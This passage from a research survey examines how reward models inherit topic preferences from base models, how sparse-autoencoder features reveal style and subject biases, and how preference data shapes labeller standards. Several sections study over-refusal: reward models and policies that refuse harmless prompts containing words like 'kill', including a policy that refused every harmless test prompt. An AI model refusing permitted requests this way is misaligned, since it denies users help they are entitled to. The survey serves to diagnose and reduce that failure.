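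They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Working backwards from the formula for the best policy in reinforcement learning, the reward that would turn a model with probabilities p into one with probabilities q is

r = β · log(q / p) + c(x),

where c(x) is again an arbitrary prompt offset. The raw ratio exaggerates changes in tokens that neither model would ever write. A rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion gives log(q / p) = 6.9, compared with only 1.8 for a rise from 10% to 60%. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

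score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The first token now scores almost zero, and the second scores 0.35 × 1.79 = 0.63. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the target, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens for the "greatest thing" question, and "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

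### How much preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference training removes the inherited difference by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They trained one pair on about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset and the other pairs on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from the Unified Feedback dataset.

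On the Skywork data, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Across the runs, the amount of data mattered more than its source, and reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

That figure doesn't apply to every model. Reward models based on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with Llama-based or Gemma-based models. Two released reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had added a training term to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

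By contrast, Kumar and colleagues found that the preference data mattered more than the starting model for phrases such as "I am a woman." One possible reason is that few preference pairs compare an answer about independence with one about friendship, so training may do little to change the inherited ranking. Counting such pairs in the Skywork data would help test this.

All of this evidence rests on very short answers, which reward models rarely see in training. The scores can also depend heavily on details that have nothing to do with the subject. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6, but in the 2025 search for longer strings, the same word between pairs of asterisks scored 9.0. That gain is several times the difference between "love" and "miracle". Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in longer, often ungrammatical strings. They did not test whether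 an essay about independence scores higher than an equally good essay about friendship.

### Features inside a preference model

Researchers can study ordinary answers by looking inside the reward model. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Smith and Brinkmann (2024) did this with an early reward model of about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. They trained a sparse autoencoder at each of six layers, which gave about 32,000 features per layer. Using the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, they estimated every feature's effect with a fast approximation, then checked the 300 strongest by removing each one and rescoring the text.

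Most of the features described concern how something is said rather than its subject. Features for web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the score, while those for thanking the assistant and admitting that the user was right raised it. In one case, removing the "I don't know" feature raised an answer's score from 4.8 to 6.0.

Smith and Brinkmann then edited texts to see whether the features worked as their names suggested. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and made-up web addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Removing the matching features usually shrank these differences but didn't eliminate them, so other parts of the model also contributed.

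The two clearest subject features responded to film titles and to the names of famous people. Smith and Brinkmann could not use either one to write text that changed the score as expected. Smith suspected that both belonged to a group of features for items in a list, in which case they reflect format more than subject.

A reader of the post counted web addresses in the HH-RLHF training data. Only the rejected answer contained "https://" in 940 pairs, and only the preferred answer did in 199. A reward model could therefore fit these labels better by penalising web addresses, even though this would favour the wrong answer in nearly a fifth of those pairs. The counts for "I don't know" were much closer, with 230 pairs where only the rejected answer contained it and 165 where only the preferred one did.

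Another reader asked whether the sparse autoencoders were necessary, since a researcher could read high-scoring answers, notice that many contain "thank you", and test the phrase directly. Smith and Brinkmann had not compared the two methods. Smith replied that features can also expose accidental changes. Someone who shortens an answer to test length might cut its final full stop, and a punctuation feature would reveal the mistake. The same check would be useful when a researcher rewrites an answer to change its topic.

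### A reward model built on features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the features part of the scoring itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, removed all the later layers, and gave each feature a single weight. The score is

r = Σ zᵢ · wᵢ,

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i responds to the text and wᵢ is its weight. They kept the autoencoder fixed and trained the earlier layers and the weights on the Skywork preference pairs. GPT-4o then named the features after reading sentences that activated them.

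| Name from GPT-4o | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 |
| General advice, including technology and science | +7.6 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 |
| Numerical calculations and problem-solving | +3.5 |
| Violence and crime | −5.8 |
| Risk-taking and consequences (of illegal acts) | −8.9 |

Topics are much more prominent in Zhang and colleagues' results than in Smith and Brinkmann's. This may be partly because Zhang's team trained their autoencoder only on the last token of each sentence, hoping to capture the theme of a passage instead of individual words.

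A positive weight for calculations does not establish a bias towards mathematics, since it can be fair when the reward model compares answers to the same prompt. It can still create an offset between subjects when prompts are pooled. Suppose the feature has a strength of 1,000 in a fully worked solution, 800 in a sketchier solution to the same problem and zero in a recipe, and so adds 0.80, 0.64 and nothing to their scores. Between the two solutions, the feature gives the fuller one a lead of only 0.16, which may be deserved, and preference training uses only that difference. A filter that pools prompts would also give the sketchier solution a lead of 0.64 over the recipe. This is one way a filter like the one considered for the Tulu dataset could end up keeping mostly mathematics and code.

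Building the reward from features did not make it less accurate. The version with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model nearly twice its size. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size reduced the score to 68.4, so the features help the model judge answers.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety-related feature. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for other answers. The feature clearly affects the score, but this result does not confirm that its name is accurate.

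### How far to trust names and weights

The example sentences suggest that some feature names are imprecise. The same sentence about reusable computer code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". One of the examples for "ethical considerations" is a polite invitation to ask more questions. If the feature responds partly to polite endings, its positive weight is weaker evidence that the reward model favors ethical content. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training method doesn't guarantee features that match human concepts.

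In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on safety preferences. To check GPT-4o's judgement, they had both GPT-4o and human annotators rate how relevant 500 features were to safety. The ratings were identical for more than 80%. However, GPT-4o and the annotators had read the same example texts, so they could agree and still be wrong about what activates a feature.

GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature in that study as capturing content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material. Such content should be more common in rejected answers, but by the study's formula, the feature was at least 3.9 times as active in preferred answers as in rejected ones. It may activate on any discussion of such material, including answers that condemn it.

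Features tied to a sensitive subject can still carry information about quality. Shi and colleagues used 32 safety-related features to find suspicious preference pairs, removed the worst 4% and trained new reward models. Accuracy on safety rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Removing the same number of pairs at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%. The gains are small, but suppressing these features as topic bias might make a model worse at recognising good answers.

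Formatting is easier to treat as a fault. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 500 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same words, but one had headings, lists and bold type and the other was plain text. They found the ten features that responded most reliably to formatting and switched them off. Across six reward models, accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style can favour the wrong answer, rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Most of the formatting features were in the second to fourth layers, but the search covered only the first ten layers because the autoencoders did not work well on later ones.

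Subject matter is harder to isolate than formatting, because an investigator can remove an answer's headings without changing its meaning but can't remove the chemistry from a chemistry answer. Subject features may also be harder than formatting features to separate from quality inside the model. When Zhang and colleagues built a smaller reward model on features from layer 7 instead of layer 14, its RewardBench 2 score fell from 62.5 to 36.2. Much of the information used to judge an answer therefore seems to develop well after the layers where Sun and colleagues found formatting.

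A feature's weight can also be a poor guide to its effect in an ordinary reward model, where later layers continue to process the text. For 64 components of two released reward models, Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared how much each component directly added to the final score with how much the score changed when Nadaf replaced the component's activity with its activity on the other answer in the pair. Components that added more to the score did not tend to have larger effects when replaced. The average rank correlation between the two measurements was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

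For one Skywork pair, the last layer made the largest direct contribution to the score, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing part of the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Nadaf used only one pair for each of three kinds of quality and tested whole components rather than sparse features, so the exact correlations are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' design avoids part of the problem because its score is exactly the weighted sum of its features. In other reward models, an investigator who finds a large weight on a chemistry feature would still need to remove the feature and score the answers again, as Smith and Brinkmann did.

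## Safety vocabulary and the preference for refusing

"How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, so an answer that gives the right command should score higher than one that apologises and declines to help. But if the reward model's training data contained many dangerous questions with the word "kill", and labellers preferred answers that refused to help with them, the model may have learned to favour a refusal whenever the word appears. It would then be applying a domain-dependent criterion, suited to dangerous questions, to harmless ones.

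Most dangerous requests contain alarming words and most harmless ones don't, so a reward model that reacts only to vocabulary can do well on an ordinary safety test. Separating the effect of vocabulary from the effect of danger requires harmless prompts that contain alarming words and dangerous prompts that don't. The table gives invented values for the refusal's lead, which is the refusal's score minus the helpful answer's score.

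| Prompt | Reacts to danger | Reacts to words | Always favours refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I stop a Python process? | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| How do I kill my neighbour? | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| What can I put in my neighbour's tea so that she never wakes up? | +2 | −2 | +2 |

The two Python questions mean the same thing, so any difference between their rows must come from the use of "kill" rather than "stop". A reward model that always favours refusing gets both questions wrong, not just the one with "kill".

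### What the XSTest pairs can detect

*RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that includes two sets of answer pairs based on XSTest, a hand-written collection of prompts. In the 250 "should respond" pairs, the prompt is harmless but contains a trigger word, and the preferred answer helps. In the 154 "should refuse" pairs, the request is unsafe and the preferred answer declines.

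A reward model that always favours refusing gets 100% of the "should refuse" pairs right and none of the others, and one that always favours complying does the reverse. A single safety score can hide this bias. In RewardBench's safety category, refusing is the correct choice for 490 of the 740 prompts, so a model that always favours refusing would be right 66% of the time.

The table below converts some of the published accuracies into how often each model preferred the refusal.

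| Model | Refusal preferred, unsafe prompts | Refusal preferred, harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 6.4% | 91.0 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 100.0% | 12.8% | 87.2 |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2% | 5.2% | 61.0 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 91.6% | 43.2% | 48.4 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 51.3% | 7.6% | 43.7 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5% | 58.4% | 22.1 |

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred refusals even on most of the harmless prompts. UltraRM-13B made the opposite mistake, preferring compliance on a third of the unsafe requests, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to training that focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. UltraRM still separated harmless from unsafe prompts much better than Qwen did.

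The two models that most often preferred wrongful refusals, Qwen and StableLM, are chat models trained with DPO. Lambert and colleagues computed these models' rewards from the probabilities they gave each answer. The two best results came from purpose-built reward models, so even in 2024 not all reward models favored wrongful refusals.

These pairs also can't show that the trigger word caused a wrongful refusal. Qwen might have favoured refusals on harmless prompts without trigger words too, and RewardBench has no matching set of such prompts. Testing this would require changing "kill" to "stop" in the prompt, keeping both answers the same, and checking whether the refusal's scoring lead shrinks.

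### Newer tests of reward models

Safety looks close to solved on RewardBench 2. Its 450 safety prompts draw on CoCoNot, an earlier dataset about when a language model should comply with a request. In results Malik and colleagues published in 2025, the 21 leading reward models chose the correct one of four answers 88.1% to 96.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The same models scored only 35% to 66% on following precise instructions.

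Malik and colleagues describe each safety item as having one answer that does not comply with the request and three that do, with only one counted as right. A reward model that always preferred refusing could therefore score close to 100%. So the scores don't show why the seven Skywork reward models (92% to 97%) did better than the Gemini and Claude models used as judges (88% to 91%). The judges may have missed more dangers, or the Skywork models may lean further towards refusing.

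*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), first released as *Misaligned by Reward*, describes a newer test with a similar gap. Five well-known reward models scored one safe and one unsafe answer to each of 1,183 prompts. The safe answer is always the right one, so the test cannot reveal a preference for refusing harmless requests. The models preferred the safe answer in 84.0% to 92.2% of pairs. Four did worst on discrimination (76% to 86%) and scored 90% to 96% on dangerous information.

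Another of their experiments is closer to over-refusal because it tests whether a reward model will favor an irrelevant answer to avoid a sensitive association. It uses StereoSet, which gives each short context a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an irrelevant continuation. Four of the five reward models preferred the stereotypical sentence to the irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs, as models that reward relevance should. InternLM2-7B preferred the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time overall, and about 64% of the time when the stereotype was about race. Among 16 reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more strongly also tended to favor relevance less, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

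InternLM2-7B's behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly asked for a continuation, its preference for the irrelevant sentence fell from 56% to about 13%. A reward model can therefore appear averse to a subject partly because the prompt didn't specify what kind of answer the user wanted.

The choice between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences also varied by subject. Twelve of the 16 reward models clearly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse, but on race, seven leaned towards stereotypes and seven against. One Skywork model looked neutral on average because its preferences on different subjects nearly cancelled out.

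### A claim that context matters more than keywords

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) conclude that reward models respond to supportive, safety-minded framing rather than isolated keywords. They trained models on HH-RLHF and applied SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each word contributed to a result.

The main example is a user who feels better when drunk. The preferred answer suggests deep breaths and mindfulness, while the rejected one expresses pleasure that the user is enjoying the alcohol. SHAP gives "alcohol" a contribution of +0.72 in the preferred answer and +0.14 in the rejected one, which is some evidence that the word's effect depends on context.

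But "alcohol" is also the strongest word in the preferred answer, contributing two and a half times as much as "mindfulness" (+0.29). Other strong words include "breaths", "deep" and "stressed". A reward model that simply rewarded therapy vocabulary could produce much the same pattern. The two answers also differ in almost every other word, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the context around "alcohol".

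The detailed word analysis covers only two pairs. In the second, about pranks on a school pupil, both answers are bad and the largest LIME weight is just −0.0035. Oprea and Bâra did not swap a keyword while keeping the rest of the text the same, or put the supportive words into a harmful answer. One test would be to score a reply that recommends mindfulness after each drink. If it scored nearly as well as the original advice, the vocabulary would explain most of the score.

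They also report that refusals were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, at 72% to 73%, and conclude that refusing alone does not introduce a strong bias. But the dataset contains many everyday requests, so a rate this high probably means the detector counted ordinary answers as refusals. Even an accurate overall rate could hide a bias, because labellers might prefer refusals on dangerous subjects and reject them on harmless ones. The evidence shows that a word's influence can vary with context, but it doesn't rule out that keywords drive the scores.

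### Words that make policies refuse

The evidence about individual words is much stronger for policies than for reward models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes the most direct experiment. Researchers trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests, mostly with answers that gave reasons but no explicit refusal. For each version, they chose one word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot") and added a refusal statement to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained it. They tested each version on 50 harmless requests per word. Compliance fell for requests with the chosen word and stayed about the same for the others. A word can therefore become a cue for refusing simply because requests containing it were refused in the training data.

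Harmless wording can also cue a refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of harmful requests, and they call what remains a refusal trigger. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally.

A version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little declined 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After supervised fine-tuning on the harmful requests paired with refusals, it declined all of the rewrites. When ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset carried 80% of the weight in training, it still declined 71%. The rate fell to 45% for looser rewrites that dropped details such as the filing cabinet, so the refusals depended partly on resemblance to the training requests.

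Resemblance can't explain all of the refusals. In the main experiment, a model trained with Alpaca as its harmless data declined 96% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions that are unlikely to sound dangerous, which looks more like a general habit of refusing. Replacing about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples based on the triggers cut GSM8K refusals to 1%. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, which are harmless but look unsafe, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%. The model also became somewhat less safe, as its compliance with three sets of harmful requests rose from between 0% and 1.4% to between 2% and 8%.

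In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how single words affect refusals in eight openly available models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an uninfluential word changed it by at most 2 points. The meaning stayed the same, so this is good evidence that these policies respond to wording as well as to the request.

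They then built a lexicon for Qwen3.5-4B by adding each of 71,583 words to the end of harmless prompts and measuring the change in an internal signal linked to refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime raised this signal the most. When they added the ten strongest words to 20 new prompts that the model almost never refused, the refusal rate rose 37 points more than with neutral words.

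Two details make the lexicon less like a fixed list of forbidden words:

- A word's rank depended on the prompts used to measure it. "Bomb" was in the 97th percentile when the model already tended to refuse the prompts, but only in the 70th when it almost always answered them. The two rankings had a correlation of just 0.32.
- In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It may have been declining what it took to be a new and stranger question, which is a different mistake from reacting to the word alone.

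The synonym experiment avoids the second problem, because the replacement leaves the request intact.

### Why over-refusal does not identify the reward model

The supervised experiments with refusal triggers produced severe over-refusal without any reward model. The lexicon study tested finished models, so their sensitivity to words could come from supervised examples, a reward model, or another part of training.

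A policy can learn to over-refuse even from accurate scores. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) score the final answer to a harmful prompt as one minus the highest harm rating from a moderation system. A polite refusal correctly earns nearly the maximum score. But if every training prompt were harmful, a policy that refused everything would also earn nearly the maximum, and training would not discourage it from refusing harmless requests, such as requests for recipes. Kim and Kumar therefore mix in harmless prompts, where the reward is the average of a Skywork reward model's score and a GPT-5-mini rating. They also argue that policies trained to reason about safety often use the reasoning only to justify a decision they have already reached, which is another way over-refusal can arise without a biased score.

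To show that the reward model is at fault, an investigator has to compare its scores for refusals and helpful answers to the same harmless prompts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a case at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their first policy trained with human safety preferences refused every harmless prompt in the test set. They found that the reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high on average as helpful answers.

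The cause was a gap in the preference data. Labellers had been told to collect varied answers, but only a third of the harmless prompts included a badly rated refusal. Across the safety data, which made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. Mu and colleagues replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and the next policy no longer refused everything.

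In this case, near-equal average scores for refusals and helpful answers were enough to ruin the policy, presumably because a stock refusal is easy to produce and fits any prompt. The missing examples are a different problem from conflicting labels, where one dataset prefers a refusal that another rejects. Because the failure affected every harmless prompt, it is stronger evidence of a general preference for refusing than of a reaction to particular words.

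### Replacing the single score with language

A reward model's single score for a whole answer doesn't show the policy which part was unsafe, and refusing outright is the simplest way to avoid all the unsafe parts. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, AAAI 2025) trains the reward model to generate text instead of a score. The model learns to turn a rejected answer into the preferred one and to repeat a preferred answer unchanged.

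They then turn the text into a reward for each token. Suppose the policy writes "Rest it for two days" and the reward model would have written "Rest it for three weeks". The words "Rest it for" get +1 each, and "two" gets −1. If the reward model would have continued "Rest it for two" with "days", that word gets 0. The positive rewards are necessary because, with penalties alone, the larger of two policies wrote nothing 86% of the time.

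Training Llama 2 7B for safety with an ordinary single-score reward model lowered a measure of its answers' usefulness from −2.65 to −12.23. Training with the token-by-token reward lowered it only to −4.03. The token-by-token reward also improved safety more, and the trained model's answers beat the starting model's in 81% of comparisons, against 60% with the single score. A smaller model showed the same pattern.

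Most of the benefit for usefulness seems to come from rewarding individual tokens. When Zhou and colleagues added the token rewards into one number per answer, usefulness dropped to −8.22 and the safety win rate was 64%. The usefulness score comes from another reward model, which may have its own biases about refusals. The difference was smaller on MT-Bench, a separate test of conversation, where the score started at 5.81 and fell to 5.23 with the single reward and 5.51 with token rewards. Zhou and colleagues did not test harmless prompts with alarming words, so the results show less loss of usefulness overall but not whether the policy learned to ignore those words.

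### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues took a different approach, keeping a reward model trained only on helpfulness and adding a second reward for following written rules. The rules first sort prompts into those that call for a firm refusal, a sympathetic refusal or full compliance. A language model acting as grader then estimates the probability that statements such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response refuses" are true of an answer. The total reward is

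R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y),

where r is the helpfulness score, φᵢ is a feature based on the grader's probabilities and wᵢ is its weight. They fit the weights on synthetic answers so that, for example, a helpful answer to the Python question outscores a refusal by at least one point where possible. A refusal of a harmless prompt then loses reward directly, even if the preference data contained too few bad refusals.

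Members of the research team compared answers from three policies without knowing which policy had written each one. The first two columns below show their results, and the third shows an automatic measurement on XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Safety training | No disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused | XSTest prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
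| Human preferences | 100.0% | 84.7% | 95.5% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 99.5% |

Even after training on the repaired data, the human-preference policy refused 15% of harmless prompts. Using rules removed most of those refusals, with a small loss of safety. The loss was slightly larger on unsafe prompts from real conversations, where 96.0% of answers had no disallowed content with rules, compared with 99.8% with human preferences. In a further experiment with smaller policies, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusal by about 16 percentage points.

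The rules work only if the automatic classifier that chose the category for each training prompt can tell harmless prompts from dangerous ones. Human labels agreed with it for 85% of the prompts it marked as harmless. If it had put the Python question in the category for criminal advice, the rules would have rewarded a refusal. Policies trained with small graders also refused more harmless prompts. The largest grader judged individual statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%.

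In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a safe-completion reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety. It also depends on a grader, but it tolerates some error on the Python question. Suppose the correct command gets 0.9 for helpfulness and a refusal gets 0.2, and the grader considers the refusal perfectly safe. The refusal's reward is then 0.2, so it outscores the command only if the word "kill" leads the grader to rate the command's safety below about 0.22.

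## What preference datasets teach about topics

OpenAI researchers traced one policy's refusals to their preference data by counting how often refusals appeared as good and bad examples, but they already knew which pattern to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such patterns without choosing them in advance. Across seven public datasets, the researchers found that the people who labelled different datasets often preferred opposite things. Developers commonly train one reward model on several datasets, so the model could learn to judge different subjects by different groups' standards.

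### From a pair of answers to a named preference

Movva and colleagues turn each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. For each dataset, they then train a separate sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it. If a feature tracks jokes, for example, a positive value means that answer A has more jokes than answer B.

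To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the two answers. GPT-5 mini then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these marks clearly correlate with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

The last step is a logistic regression for each feature, which estimates how the feature relates to the labels:

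P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. The regression includes length because labellers often prefer longer answers, so without that term they would seem to prefer any feature that is common in long answers.

Each result is a change in win rate, meaning A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B has more, with the difference in length held constant. Because A and B are randomly ordered, a change of −31 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins roughly 35% of the time.

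The features explain some datasets much better than others. Movva and colleagues compared them with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing in Chatbot Arena but only 30% in HH-RLHF, so they miss much of what HH-RLHF's labellers preferred.

Two choices limit what the method can find about topics. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so the results don't cover those subjects. They also embedded only the answers, so each result is an average over all the prompts in a dataset. A feature that helps on one subject and hurts on another could therefore look neutral. Adding information about the prompt improved predictions only slightly on average, but the gain was larger in HH-RLHF.

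### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call a feature a **measurable preference** if it differs between the two answers in a pair, and an **expressed preference** if it also predicts which answer the labeller chose. If both answers to every question about marriage reflect traditional values, the labels can't show whether people would have preferred a secular answer. The autoencoder finds measurable preferences without using labels, and the regression then finds the expressed ones.

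What a dataset can measure depends heavily on who or what wrote its answers. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, people discussed their values with chatbots. PRISM's answers, which come from 21 language models, differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. Those answers differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel.

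Community Alignment has many pairs whose answers are about different topics, so its labels can do more than PRISM's to correct an answer-topic effect. But the same pairs can also teach a reward model a new topic preference.

### What the labellers preferred

The main figures below are the same in the conference version and the October 2025 preprint. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the feature was active.

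| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
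| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Does not emphasise technological solutions | +19 | 11% |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on luxury | −10 | 10% |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 | 4% |

Arena's voters disliked refusals more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that voters had usually chosen an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. Answers that avoided sexual content still lost more often after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so voters were not only voting against refusals.

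Labellers of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, tended to have the opposite preference. The results need not conflict, because the figures describe different features on different prompts. The Arena examples that Movva and colleagues print are requests for sexual or grotesque fiction, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime. Someone could reasonably want such fiction and still prefer that a chatbot refuse to help with a burglary.

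To compare the datasets more directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and had GPT-5 mini mark them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate in Arena and on Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users preferred answers with a critical stance, while Community Alignment's labellers preferred answers without one. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which was the feature PRISM's labellers disliked most. Each feature had the same definition across datasets, so these comparisons are better evidence of conflicting standards than the figures on refusals. However, the prompts still differ between datasets, and a joke may suit a Reddit thread better than a question about abortion.

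### Why sustainability lost

Emphasising sustainability had one of the largest effects of any subject in the seven datasets. Movva and colleagues suggest that labellers disfavoured answers that did this because sustainability was irrelevant to the request. For example, when one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the preferred answer recommended a black tuxedo, and the rejected one suggested renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Another user wanted help building a website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. The labellers were probably not hostile to sustainability itself, since 75% described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

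These labels look right for their prompts, but a reward model trained on them may learn to lower the score of any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user asks how to insulate a house. The dataset could prevent this if it also had enough pairs in which sustainability was relevant and the answer that discussed it was preferred.

Labellers also disagreed in ways the average does not show. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each preference varied between labellers, and sustainability was among the most variable of the 31 features in Community Alignment. If preferences follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about one in ten labellers favoured answers that emphasised sustainability. The preference also varied with country and political views. By contrast, labellers differed little in their preferences about food or outdoor activities.

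All of these results are correlations, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which features caused people's choices. The regression for each feature controls for length but not for the other features, so part of the 34-point drop may have another cause. For example, Community Alignment's labellers strongly preferred direct, practical answers (+36 points), and the answers about sustainability may often have been less direct. Movva and colleagues also point out that a reward model can learn a feature that merely correlates with the labels.

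### Domains in current training mixtures

Most leading developers do not publish their preference pairs, as Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data is the Algorithm*. Open mixtures give some idea of the proportions:

- *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has 40,476 samples, of which 46.0% are general, 21.9% code, 19.9% multilingual and 12.2% science, technology, engineering and mathematics.
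- *RM-OPD* (2026) combines about 25,000 pairs each for mathematics, code and safety, and draws equally on the three in every training batch.
- *EnGRICH* (2026) uses 60,000 pairs covering general assistance, mathematics, code, safety, instruction following and writing.
- *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) draws about 109,000 pairs from four public sources.

Djuhera and colleagues had a language model label the tasks in four general datasets. Requests for information made up 37% to 51% of each. Mathematics made up 29% of the ORPO dataset and 17% of the Tulu mixture, while editing, role-playing, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6%.

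Figures for subjects are rarer than figures for tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that, of 5,000 chat prompts, 24.0% were about technology, 13.3% about arts and entertainment, 10.6% about food, travel and lifestyle, and 10.2% about business. These prompts were for reinforcement learning, so preference datasets may have different proportions.

For topic bias, the number of pairs in each domain may matter less than where they came from. The mixture described in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) takes 8,000 code pairs from a dataset of deliberately broken programs, 9,371 safety pairs from a version of HH-RLHF, and 36,255 general pairs from HelpSteer3. HH-RLHF itself has separate subsets for helpfulness and harmlessness, which *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) treats as conflicting objectives. *Themis* (2026) adds Arena votes to pairs from the Skywork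 and HelpSteer3 datasets.

Different domains within one dataset may also be labelled by different people. One company labelled HelpSteer3's general, science and code pairs, and another labelled the multilingual pairs. The second company's labellers more often rated one answer only slightly better than the other. The HelpSteer3 paper suggests that the companies may have trained their labellers differently. A reward model trained on these strength ratings could learn to score good and bad answers closer together in languages other than English, even if the answers differed just as much in quality.

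### How a subject could become a clue

Pooling could teach a reward model to apply different standards to different subjects in five steps:

1. The sources in a pool cover different subjects. Published mixtures show this for broad domains such as code and safety.
2. Labellers in different sources prefer different things. Movva and colleagues show this, though only as correlations.
3. The reward model uses the subject to work out which labellers' standard applies. This is an inference, with some indirect evidence.
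4. Using the subject reduces the training loss. This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula whenever the subject helps to predict the labels.
5. The reward model then applies the same standard to new prompts on that subject. This is also an inference. A direct test would plant a correlation between a subject and the labels in otherwise identical training data.

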